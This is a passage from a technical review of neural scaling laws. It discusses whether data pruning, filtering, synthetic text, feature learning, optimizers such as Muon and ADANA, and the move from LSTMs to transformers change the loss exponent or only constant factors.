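Neither result rules out the softmax theory for large language models. That theory depends on tokens having slightly different scores, which doesn't happen in an unbiased random walk because each neighbour is equally likely to come next. The data exponent of 0.41 for real text is above both competing predictions, possibly because of the short context. Once a model can use most of its context, its loss approaches the floor for that context length, and Cagnetta and colleagues found that it does so faster than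 their main scaling law predicts.

### Changing only the data

A more direct test would be to train the same network on datasets that differ in one statistic and hold everything else fixed. Changing that statistic should change the slope of the curve if the data determine the exponent, but only the coefficient if softmax does.

Liu and colleagues did this with their one-layer toy network, giving the inputs variances that followed power laws with different exponents. In a separate experiment, they did the same for the target scores. The loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3, and only the coefficient seemed to change. They then removed softmax and trained the same layer with squared error. With equal input variances, the loss fell exponentially. With variances proportional to i^(-2), where i is the position in the sorted list, it followed a power law with an exponent of about 1/2. In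 this network, therefore, the data affected the exponent only without softmax. But the experiment varied only the variances, not the frequency of separate skills or the distance between related words.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) found the opposite result by changing frequencies. It trained models on artificial data whose items had power-law frequencies and varied the exponent from 1.3 to 2.1. The loss fell more steeply with data when rare items made up less of the total, as the data theories predict.

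Experiments with real text have been less controlled. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reviews tests on machine-translation models from 2022. Filtering the data or adding random noise left the data exponent mostly unchanged, but back-translation, which adds sentence pairs made by another translation system, gave a worse exponent. Some changes to the data may therefore affect only the coefficient, while others affect the exponent.

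The comparison between TinyStories and WikiText isn't decisive either. The two datasets differ in many ways, and the measured exponents describe the total loss, including the irreducible part. If WikiText has a higher irreducible loss, its curve would look flatter even if the reducible loss fell at the same rate on both.

A better experiment would use artificial languages in which researchers can adjust γ and β separately. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work with such languages. In their theory, doubling γ while keeping β fixed should double the data exponent, as long as the model still learns quickly to use the context available to it. In Liu and Gore's theory, the exponent should stay at 1/3 once predictions are sharp. Researchers could also calculate the irreducible loss from the rules of the language instead of fitting it.

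None of these studies ran that test on deep transformers with enough data to make their predictions precise. If the irreducible loss is known, the result should be easy to interpret, because a thousandfold increase in data would reduce the rest of the loss to 27% of its starting value with an exponent of 0.19 and to 10% with an exponent of 1/3.

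## Choosing training data to beat the power law

If the training data determines the exponent, a developer might get a steeper curve by selecting examples instead of taking them at random. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) developed such a method from theory and tested it on images. The method, data pruning, ranks examples by difficulty and discards many of them before training. In theory, the error then falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, which is faster than any power law.

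### Why random examples become redundant

The theory describes a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on the sign of the sum. Its weights define a flat boundary between the "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs. A "teacher" perceptron labels P random inputs, and a "student" perceptron learns from these examples. The student's error is the share of inputs that the two perceptrons label differently, which are the inputs that lie between their boundaries.

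A rough calculation shows why the student's progress slows down:

1. If the student's error is ε, a new random example falls between the boundaries with probability ε. Anywhere else, the student already gives the right answer and learns little.
2. An example that does fall between the boundaries removes a roughly constant fraction of the error.
3. On average, each random example therefore lowers the error by an amount proportional to ε². The error then falls as N/P, a power law with an exponent of 1.

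If every example fell between the boundaries, each would lower the error by an amount proportional to the current error, ε, so the error would fall exponentially. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed this by calculating how much the student learns from each example. With random data the amount shrinks towards zero, but with the best pruning it approaches 1 nat.

The method finds useful examples by briefly training another perceptron, the probe, and ranking examples as harder the closer they are to its boundary. A new student then trains only on the hardest examples. The share kept has to shrink as the dataset grows. If it stays fixed, for example at 10%, the error falls exponentially at first, but eventually the student would already get most of the kept examples right, and the power law returns with its old exponent.

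Hard examples help only when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, the student does better with easy examples, because it hasn't yet learned roughly where the boundary lies, and examples close to the boundary provide little information about that.

The exponential law applies to the number of examples kept, not the number collected. To cut its error to a tenth, the student needs examples from a band around the boundary that is about a tenth as wide, and finding them takes roughly ten times as many candidates. Pruning therefore reduces the amount of training, but the amount of raw data needed still follows a power law.

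The ranking also has to be very accurate. A probe whose boundary is tilted 10° from the teacher's is wrong on only 5.6% of inputs, yet with large datasets, keeping less than 24% of the examples no longer helps. At 20°, the limit is 46%. Below these limits, the supposedly hard examples are close to the probe's boundary but not to the teacher's, and the error goes back to following a power law.

### The image experiments

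Sorscher and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories). On all three, the error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept, as long as they pruned larger datasets more heavily. For SVHN they trained another 300 networks close to the best trade-off, and an exponential curve fitted the results much better than a power law. The SVHN results also depended on how well the images were ranked. The error stayed above a power-law limit when the probe used for ranking was trained for 4 passes over the data, but fell below it when the probe was trained for 40.

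The gains on ImageNet were small. The table shows how often the right category was among a network's top five guesses. With all the images, the figure was 90.8%.

| Share of ImageNet kept | Random choice | Ranked by memorization | Ranked by clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% |

The memorization score measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training set. Keeping the best 60% of images by this score did about as well as keeping a random 70%. The score takes too much computation to be practical for large datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues devised a ranking that takes less computation and needs no labels. It groups images by their representations in an existing network and treats those far from the centre of their group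 as hard. Most of the other rankings they tried had worked on small datasets but did poorly on ImageNet. All the rankings removed too many images from some categories, and the researchers had to correct for this.

The ImageNet scaling experiments didn't save any training compute, because every network trained for the same number of steps no matter how few images it had. In separate runs, the researchers cut the steps in proportion to the data, and the networks seemed to learn equally quickly. They described this evidence as preliminary.

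Pruning worked better for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a specific task. A network already trained on a larger set of images did as well when fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, collected similar results for a language model with 32 billion parameters. It scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest questions, however, scores rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 65% with a million from a different collection. They attribute the difference to the model already being strong on most questions but weak on the hardest, where it still needed more examples. This fits the perceptron theory, although they applied the theory after the results were known.

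They also tested the switch from easy to hard examples on ImageNet, using one model both to label the images and to rank them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

### Which exponent pruning can change

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that pruning can improve the exponent even when error is measured against all the data collected, not just the data kept. The proof concerns a linear classifier trained with squared error. Without pruning, its error falls as P^(-1/2), where P is the number of examples collected. Keeping only about 2N examples, where N is the number of inputs, from a thin band close to the boundary makes the error fall as P^(-1). With 40 inputs and 40,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 0.8% without pruning and 0.02%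 with the best 80 examples.

Much of this gain comes from fixing a weakness of squared error, which penalizes a student model for being too confident in a right answer, so easy examples keep shifting its decision boundary. The student model used by Sorscher and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and its error already falls as P^(-1) on random data. The proof also assumes perfect labels and a perfect ranking of examples by difficulty. When data are scarce, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of examples, or all of them if the ranking is poor.

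*Effective Frontiers* suggests changing the exponents of larger networks by pruning the data or by using a curriculum, which presents examples in a deliberate order or changes their weights during training. Its data exponent is (α−1)/α, where the frequency of pattern k is proportional to k^(-α). This is the quanta theory's formula in different notation. The exponent for training steps is (α−1)/(αβ), where β measures how strongly training favours common patterns. Pruning is meant to raise α, and the curriculum to adjust β. If α is 1.25 and β is 2, the data exponent is 0.2 and the exponent for steps is 0.1. Lowering β to 1 would double the exponent for steps. The paper leaves both methods to future work, and its experiments, which used artificial data, tested neither.

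The proposed pruning also seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. The formulas assume that training and test data have the same frequencies, but pruning changes only the training data. If the training frequencies fall as k^(-α′) and the test frequencies still fall as k^(-α), the same argument gives a data exponent of (α−1)/α′. Raising α′ from 1.25 to 1.5 would then lower the exponent from 0.2 to 0.167, because rare patterns would become even rarer in training. Giving rare patterns more weight would lower α′ towards 1 and raise the exponent towards 0.25, the same ceiling as in the quanta theory.

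### Filtering and repeating web text

Developers of language models already discard most of the web text they collect, but their filters usually select for quality rather than difficulty. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering for quality helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times.

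The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with the most compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so models trained on them soon ran out of new text.

Even very poor text could help. Mohri and colleagues found that adding web pages with the words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, but made a model with 15 million parameters worse. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and a larger model seems better able to learn from this while distinguishing these pages from normal text.

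The gain from filtering therefore shrinks with scale and eventually becomes a loss. Mohri and colleagues forecast that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could overtake one common filter at about 10^30 operations, or about 1.7 million times Chinchilla's training compute. This forecast is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Below that scale of compute, filtering can still save compute, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to improve the exponent.

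Repeating good text has a similar limit. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a common correction that replaces D with an "effective" amount of data, which grows more slowly as text repeats. The exponent stays the same, but each training token lowers the loss by less. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes.

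*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to mixtures of good and poor text. Giving good text more weight makes it repeat sooner, and how much repetition hurts depends on scale, so the best mixture for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Their formula predicted the loss for new mixtures and larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. The formula helps a developer choose a mixture in advance, but it doesn't make the curve steeper.

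### Text written by models

Developers who run short of text can have a language model write more, but this may flatten the scaling curve. Dohmatob and colleagues cite work from 2024 which found that adding synthetic data improves a model less than adding human data does. The same work described model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models, as a change in the scaling law.

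The quanta theory suggests that a model that has learned only the n most common skills can't demonstrate the rarer ones, so another model trained only on its text should stop improving once it has learned those n. The loss would then level off instead of following a power law with a smaller exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues measured slightly higher data exponents on text from small transformers than on web text, but this doesn't settle whether the prediction is right, because they tested each model on the kind of text it had trained on.

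Selecting training examples can prevent some of the damage caused by model-generated labels. When Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image classifier on its own labels, its accuracy fell, but it stayed stable when they kept only hard examples with valid labels. In Dohmatob's later theory of linear regression, labels from a flawed model cause an error that no amount of data removes, but using a perfect ranking to select examples can eliminate part of it.

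For language models, the results depend on how developers produce the synthetic text. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned existing documents into synthetic mathematics data. The error rates of models trained on this data followed a predictable curve on a mathematics test, but the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) mixed web pages with versions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had rewritten as tutorials, tables, questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They fitted a formula to small runs and used it to choose a mixture with 32% rewritten text for a 22-billion-parameter model, trained with 33 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. That mixture gave a lower loss on general text than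 using 0%, 50% or 100% rewritten text, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

The large model also did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, though its average was slightly worse. The rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit the final model's, at least when most of the training text is still human. A second experiment used only 5 billion tokens of human text and a rewriter the same size as the final model, trained on those same tokens. Adding the rewritten text gave better results than repeating the original at every model size tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

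These experiments can't show whether rewriting changes the exponents, because the formula assumes that it doesn't. In the formula, the share of rewritten text affects only a separate penalty for repetition and the constant term, which here includes the loss from any mismatch between the training and test text. An error of 1.1% in the total loss may be a much larger share of the reducible loss, so a modest change in the exponent could go unnoticed.

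Reducing the loss by a constant amount can still save a larger factor of compute at larger scales. Suppose that rewriting lowers the loss by 0.02 nats at every scale and that the compute exponent is 1/6. Without rewriting, a model with a reducible loss of 0.16 would need 2.2 times the compute to get the same improvement, and one with a reducible loss of 0.08 would need 5.6 times. Rewriting also takes less compute relative to training as models grow. Rewriting a token takes about 5% as much compute as training the model with 22 billion parameters on it, but about 11 times as much as training a model with 100 million parameters on it.

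Some of the improvement comes from the rewriter's training data. Training only on rewritten text cut the loss on code roughly in half, and the rewriter had been trained on far more code than the web pages contained. The developer of the most capable model has no better-trained model to do the rewriting, so the second experiment is closer to their situation.

### How far the method has got

In theory, pruning a dataset with a nearly perfect ranking of its examples makes error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. For some loss functions, error also falls as a faster power law in the total number collected. Small image experiments show the exponential fall over a limited range. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the benefit was modest, and the best ranking took too much compute to use widely.

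None of the work on language models described here shows that selecting, repeating or rewriting text improves the exponent of the reducible loss, though most of it wasn't designed to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured how other improvements to training affect the exponent, ran no experiments on datasets. Developers can still save a lot of compute by choosing data well, but for now they should expect to do so through lower coefficients and a better match to the text that matters.

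Liu and Gore would expect the exponent to stay the same whatever the data. But pruning may still be able to improve it, because their one-third law depends on close calls between tokens becoming rarer as training goes on. If a developer could train only on close calls, the model would learn more from each step, and the same calculation would give an exponent of 1/2 for training time instead of 1/3. The developer would have to keep re-ranking the data as the model learned, and the compute this took would reduce the saving.

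## Changing the optimizer and the architecture

A developer can also keep the data fixed and change the optimizer (how the network learns) or the architecture (how the network is designed). Most of the changes that researchers have measured give a constant-factor gain. The clearest exception is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which seems to have raised the compute exponent by about 40%. Scaling theory did not contribute to that switch. Since then, theory has reduced the compute needed to tune large models, and it has led to an optimizer whose advantage grew with model size in its first tests.

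### When feature learning improves the exponent

The spectrum theories describe networks with fixed features, but real networks change their features as they train. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves a model that covers both cases and shows when feature learning improves the scaling exponent.

Their model starts from the features of a very wide network before training, sorted from strongest to weakest. The strength of feature k is proportional to k^(-α), and the right answer is a weighted sum of these features. A network of size N starts with N random mixtures of them. Training adjusts the output weights. It also adjusts the mixtures, at a speed the researchers can choose. If that speed is zero, the network is an ordinary kernel model. Otherwise, the network can strengthen useful features, but it can't create new ones.

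With fixed features, gradient descent learns each feature at a speed proportional to its strength, so after training time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) features. If the features beyond the kth account for a share of the answer proportional to k^(-αβ), the remaining loss is proportional to t^(-β), so β is the time exponent without feature learning.

Bordelon and colleagues call a task easy if β is above 1 and hard if it is below 1. On an easy task, the initial features can express the right answer with output weights whose squares have a finite sum. On a hard task, that sum is infinite, and the features keep getting stronger for as long as training continues. Tasks on real datasets are usually hard.

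The new exponent, χ, follows in three steps:

1. If the loss falls as t^(-χ), the model's equations imply that the features strengthen in proportion to t^(1−χ).
2. Learning for a time t with features that much stronger has the same effect as learning for a time t^(2−χ) with fixed features.
3. With fixed features, the loss after that much time is proportional to t^(-β(2−χ)). This has to match t^(-χ), so χ = β(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2β/(1 + β).

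| Time exponent with fixed features, β | With feature learning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.82× |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33× |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.05× |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | none |

The exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks. On easy tasks the features soon stop strengthening, and feature learning lowers only the coefficient.

The compute exponent improves less than the time exponent, because N parameters still capture only about N features and the parameter exponent stays the same. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, the compute exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The compute-optimal split also shifts towards larger models and fewer training steps.

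Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on four-layer networks that had to learn functions on a circle. Each function was a sum of waves, and the researchers set β above or below 1 by changing how quickly the waves got smaller. The measured exponents matched the formula in both cases. The formula also worked for networks trained on a million artificial images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, which contains millions of small artificial photographs, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster. None of the tests used text, and the theory assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, which developers don't use for language models.

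Language models already learn features, so their measured exponents include any gain from doing so. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why real networks outperform kernel models than for helping developers steepen the curve further. It also predicts that an architecture that scales better with fixed features should scale better with feature learning, because χ rises whenever β does. Developers could then choose between architectures by comparing their much simpler kernel forms, though Bordelon and colleagues say the prediction needs more testing.

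### Two theoretical answers about optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples and moves each parameter in proportion to it. Adam also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. AdamW, a version of Adam with a modified weight decay, has long been the standard for language models. Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit and makes the update about equally large in every direction, including those where the gradient is weak. Shampoo and SOAP also work on whole matrices.

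In a simple enough model, this equal treatment improves the exponent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) trained models with up to 5,000 fixed random features to imitate a small network. The variance of the inputs in position j was proportional to j^(-(1+r)), and the paper considers r of about 1 typical of language. The optimizers were simplified stand-ins for Adam and Muon, and the natural gradient, which learns all directions equally fast.

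| Optimizer | Parameter exponent, r = 0.25 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.296 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.066 | 0.014 ± 0.027 |
| Stand-in for AdamW | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.163 ± 0.069 | 0.052 ± 0.043 |
| Stand-in for Muon | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.308 ± 0.026 | 0.221 ± 0.022 |
| Natural gradient | 0.351 ± 0.015 | 0.314 ± 0.023 | 0.205 ± 0.025 |

Plain gradient descent learns high-variance directions quickly and the rest slowly. A larger model mostly adds low-variance directions, which gradient descent learns too slowly to pick up during training, so much of the extra size is wasted. When r is small, all directions have similar variance and the choice of optimizer matters less.

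The comparison probably overstates what an optimizer can do. Gradient descent had 2,000 steps at every model size, while Ramani and Jain calculated the natural gradient's result directly, as if it had unlimited steps. Because the features are fixed, gradient descent should reach nearly the same solution if it ran long enough. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of model size and a limit on training steps.

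For language models, the more relevant comparison is between the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon. At r = 1, halving the loss would take about 70 times as many features with the AdamW stand-in and 9.5 times as many with the Muon stand-in. Language models haven't shown a difference close to this large, and Ramani and Jain leave open whether their result carries over. They propose training models the size of GPT-2 on ordinary text and on text altered to have a flatter spectrum. Muon's advantage should shrink or vanish on the altered text.

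A different simple model leads to the opposite conclusion. In *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained one softmax layer to predict which of 128 classes a fixed teacher assigned to each input. The group includes Liu and Gore, who proposed that the exponents are fixed. Part of the layer's loss came from scores that were still too small, as in the one-third theory, and the rest came from weights that pointed in slightly the wrong direction.

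With SGD, both parts fell with exponents close to 1/3. With Adam, the exponent was 0.48 for the first part and 0.08 for the second, so Adam enlarged the scores faster than SGD but corrected their direction more slowly. Across seven optimizers, including Muon, twice the first exponent plus the second came to about 1, so an optimizer whose first exponent is 0.1 higher has a second exponent about 0.2 lower.

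A higher learning rate reduces the loss from small scores but increases the loss from misdirected weights, so the best rate balances them. For SGD, the best rate barely changed with the amount of data, D, while for Adam it fell roughly as D^(-1/4). Once Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimizers. Changing the learning rate during training could lower the coefficient but left the exponent at about 1/3.

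These results can both be right, because they concern different exponents. Ramani and Jain measured how squared error falls with model size after a fixed number of steps, while Lee and colleagues measured how softmax loss falls with data at the best learning rate. But each experiment trained only one layer, so neither shows what happens in a transformer.

### Muon and its rivals in language models

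*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale, whereas a better exponent would have made it grow. The study compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, each optimizer's settings were adjusted one at a time until no change helped. This tuning was needed because many earlier studies had used a poorly tuned AdamW as their baseline. Correcting only the learning rate in a common recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those reported for many new optimizers.

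No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the better-tuned AdamW, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices. Their speedup fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, a model trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests, and one trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

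A shrinking advantage could mean that Muon has a worse exponent than AdamW, or that the larger models, which are too expensive to tune directly, were trained with poor settings. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used theory to decide how the learning rate should change with model size, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

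Wen and colleagues had extrapolated their settings from smaller models, and they checked the result with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. A worse extrapolation for Muon could therefore explain part of its decline. Small tuning errors matter because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute when the compute exponent is 0.05.

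The ranking of optimizers also depends on experimental conditions. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Muon got worse as models grew, while AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of Adam, led by a wide margin at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to that study's smaller batches (fewer tokens per training step) and less thorough tuning.

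In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer using more than 250 training runs, but this didn't resolve the question. The fits gave a data exponent of 0.38 for AdamW and 0.27 for Muon, which would make Muon much worse at large scale. They also gave irreducible losses of 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, which should be equal because the optimizer can't change how predictable the text is. As in the Chinchilla refit, a lower irreducible loss came with a lower exponent. Leaving out a single run often changed the fitted coefficients greatly.

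Volkova and colleagues then used a formula with the same exponents and irreducible loss for all the optimizers. Each optimizer could only multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens by constant factors. When fitted to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, this formula predicted the losses of 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error of the separate fits. The parameter factors were all close to 1, so the optimizers differed mainly in how much the models learned from each token.

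| Optimizer | Data factor, OLMo-style models | Data factor, LLaMA-style models | Factor for running time, OLMo-style models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

A data factor of 2.08 means AdamW would need about twice as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss. Most of this advantage disappeared when measured by running time, though the time-based fit also gave Muon a parameter factor of 1.22. Running times depend heavily on hardware and code quality.

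The better forecasts support the view that optimizers give constant-factor gains. They don't prove that the exponents are equal, because the formula assumes equal exponents and fitted the existing OLMo-style runs less closely than the separate formulas did.

In one experiment, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) did find that loss fell more steeply with data under Muon than under SGD, as the paper's theory predicted. The experiment used a language model of about 100 million parameters and up to 10 billion tokens. It didn't include AdamW, the optimizer developers usually use, so it doesn't show that they would get a better exponent by switching to Muon.

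A constant factor of 1.4 is still valuable, since it cuts the compute needed by 29%. Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The switch to transformers is the best evidence that an architecture can change the exponent. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and compresses what came before into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can attend directly to any earlier token in its context.

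In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all trained on the same web text. For each type of network, they found how the best learning rate changed with size. They built one set of transformers with modern components and another with four components from the architecture's early years. They took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the result.

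| Network | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000× |
| Transformer, early components | 0.089 | 2,400× |
| Transformer, modern components | 0.093 | 1,700× |

The advantage of transformers therefore grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Replacing the early components with modern ones barely changed the exponent. AdamW and SGD also gave similar exponents, though training with SGD was less stable.

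These results contradict Sharma and Kaplan, who judged the exponents of LSTMs and transformers to be very similar. Gundlach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech, and others in which the architecture hardly affected the exponent. The new comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent much more time learning how to scale transformers. The LSTMs had only one layer at every size, while the transformers grew deeper as well as wider. But a second layer made the LSTMs worse at every size tested.

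### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran these experiments to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. That group had concluded from data on hundreds of published language models that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But most of the individual improvements that Gundlach's group tested on a small transformer, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, and with the switch from LSTMs included, they would have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

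The gap closes if the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they took as representative of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Does the saving change with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | Yes |
| From Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | Yes |
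| All other changes counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. At 10^16 operations, the total saving might be only about 20-fold. Algorithmic progress has therefore helped developers with the most compute far more than those training small models.

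These totals are very uncertain, because the largest transformers in the experiment used only about 2 × 10^17 operations. Even if the curves are right at 10^16 operations, a 25% error in the measured difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents could put the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so that finding is more reliable than the total itself.

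The estimate of 22,000 may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that it could be inflated about tenfold, because the more efficient models also tended to use more compute. A tenfold correction would bring the estimate below their own total. Their accounting also stops in 2023 and leaves out better training data, which Patel and Han argued in 2026 has been the main source of pretraining progress.

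Scale-dependent gains make the rate of progress hard to define. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the design, the models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two. A high rate of past progress measured against an old design therefore doesn't mean that current designs are still improving.

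### Where theory helped

Scaling theory played no part in the two largest gains in this record. The transformer appeared in 2017, three years before Kaplan's scaling laws, and Chinchilla's allocation came from training hundreds of models and fitting curves. Trial and error also produced many smaller changes. For example, an automated search found the optimizer Lion, which needs less memory than AdamW and came within about 5% of its speed in Wen's tests. Mathematics played a larger part in Muon, which grew out of the observation that Shampoo, without its running averages, makes each update equally large in every direction. But that observation is about optimization rather than scaling laws.

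The best example of theory leading to a practical method is maximal update parameterization, or muP, which Greg Yang and colleagues developed by studying infinitely wide networks. muP adjusts the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider, so that every layer keeps learning features at the same pace.

When a network is trained with Adam, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η. In a layer with d inputs, these changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the layer's output changes by an amount proportional to ηd. Doubling the width at the same learning rate doubles the effect of each step, which can make training unstable. muP therefore sets η proportional to 1/d. For Muon, Qiu and colleagues derive a learning rate proportional to the square root of the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs, so it stays the same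 for square matrices of any width.

A developer can then tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) calls this zero-shot transfer, meaning that the large model needs no tuning of its own. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, compute grows as the square of model size, so one run with 1.4 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 54 runs with 190 million. A developer can therefore try dozens of settings on the small model with no more compute than one extra run of the large one would take.

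muP makes tuning cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed by a run that is already well tuned, and nobody has shown that it gives a better exponent than careful tuning at every size. Its benefit for scaling is to prevent losses. In Qiu's experiments, the right rules preserved a constant-factor gain that would otherwise have vanished as the models grew.

Researchers also needed experiments to supplement the theory. With some optimizers, the best learning rate still changed across realistic widths, and Qiu and colleagues had to limit the size of the updates or split the matrices into blocks. For depth, researchers proposed dividing each layer's contribution by either the number of layers or its square root. Dividing by the number of layers worked better in deep transformers.

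Several of the studies described here use muP. Bordelon and colleagues trained their test networks with it, and some large-scale studies of Muon borrowed the muP rule for Adam, which Qiu and colleagues show is wrong for Muon. According to Wen and colleagues, it is now common to choose a large model's settings by fitting a power law to the best settings of smaller models. In their test, this came within 0.003 nats of the loss from a full search. Careful measurement can therefore do much of what muP does without the theory.

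Scaling theory has led more directly to a new way of using momentum, which adds an average of past gradients to each step. Optimizers usually average over a fixed number of recent steps. In *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) proved that averaging this way gives the same exponents as SGD without momentum in a random-feature model. They improved the exponents by averaging over more past steps as training continued, while damping the average so that noise didn't build up. If the variance in position j is proportional to j^(-(1+r)), t training steps can then have nearly the same effect as t^(2 − 1/(1+r)) ordinary steps. With r = 1, the time exponent is 1.5 times as large. The method also gave a better compute exponent than SGD for LSTMs trained on text.

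In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with AdamW and tested the resulting optimizer, ADANA, on transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss. ADANA's advantage grew with scale, as expected from a better exponent, while Muon's shrank in the same experiments.

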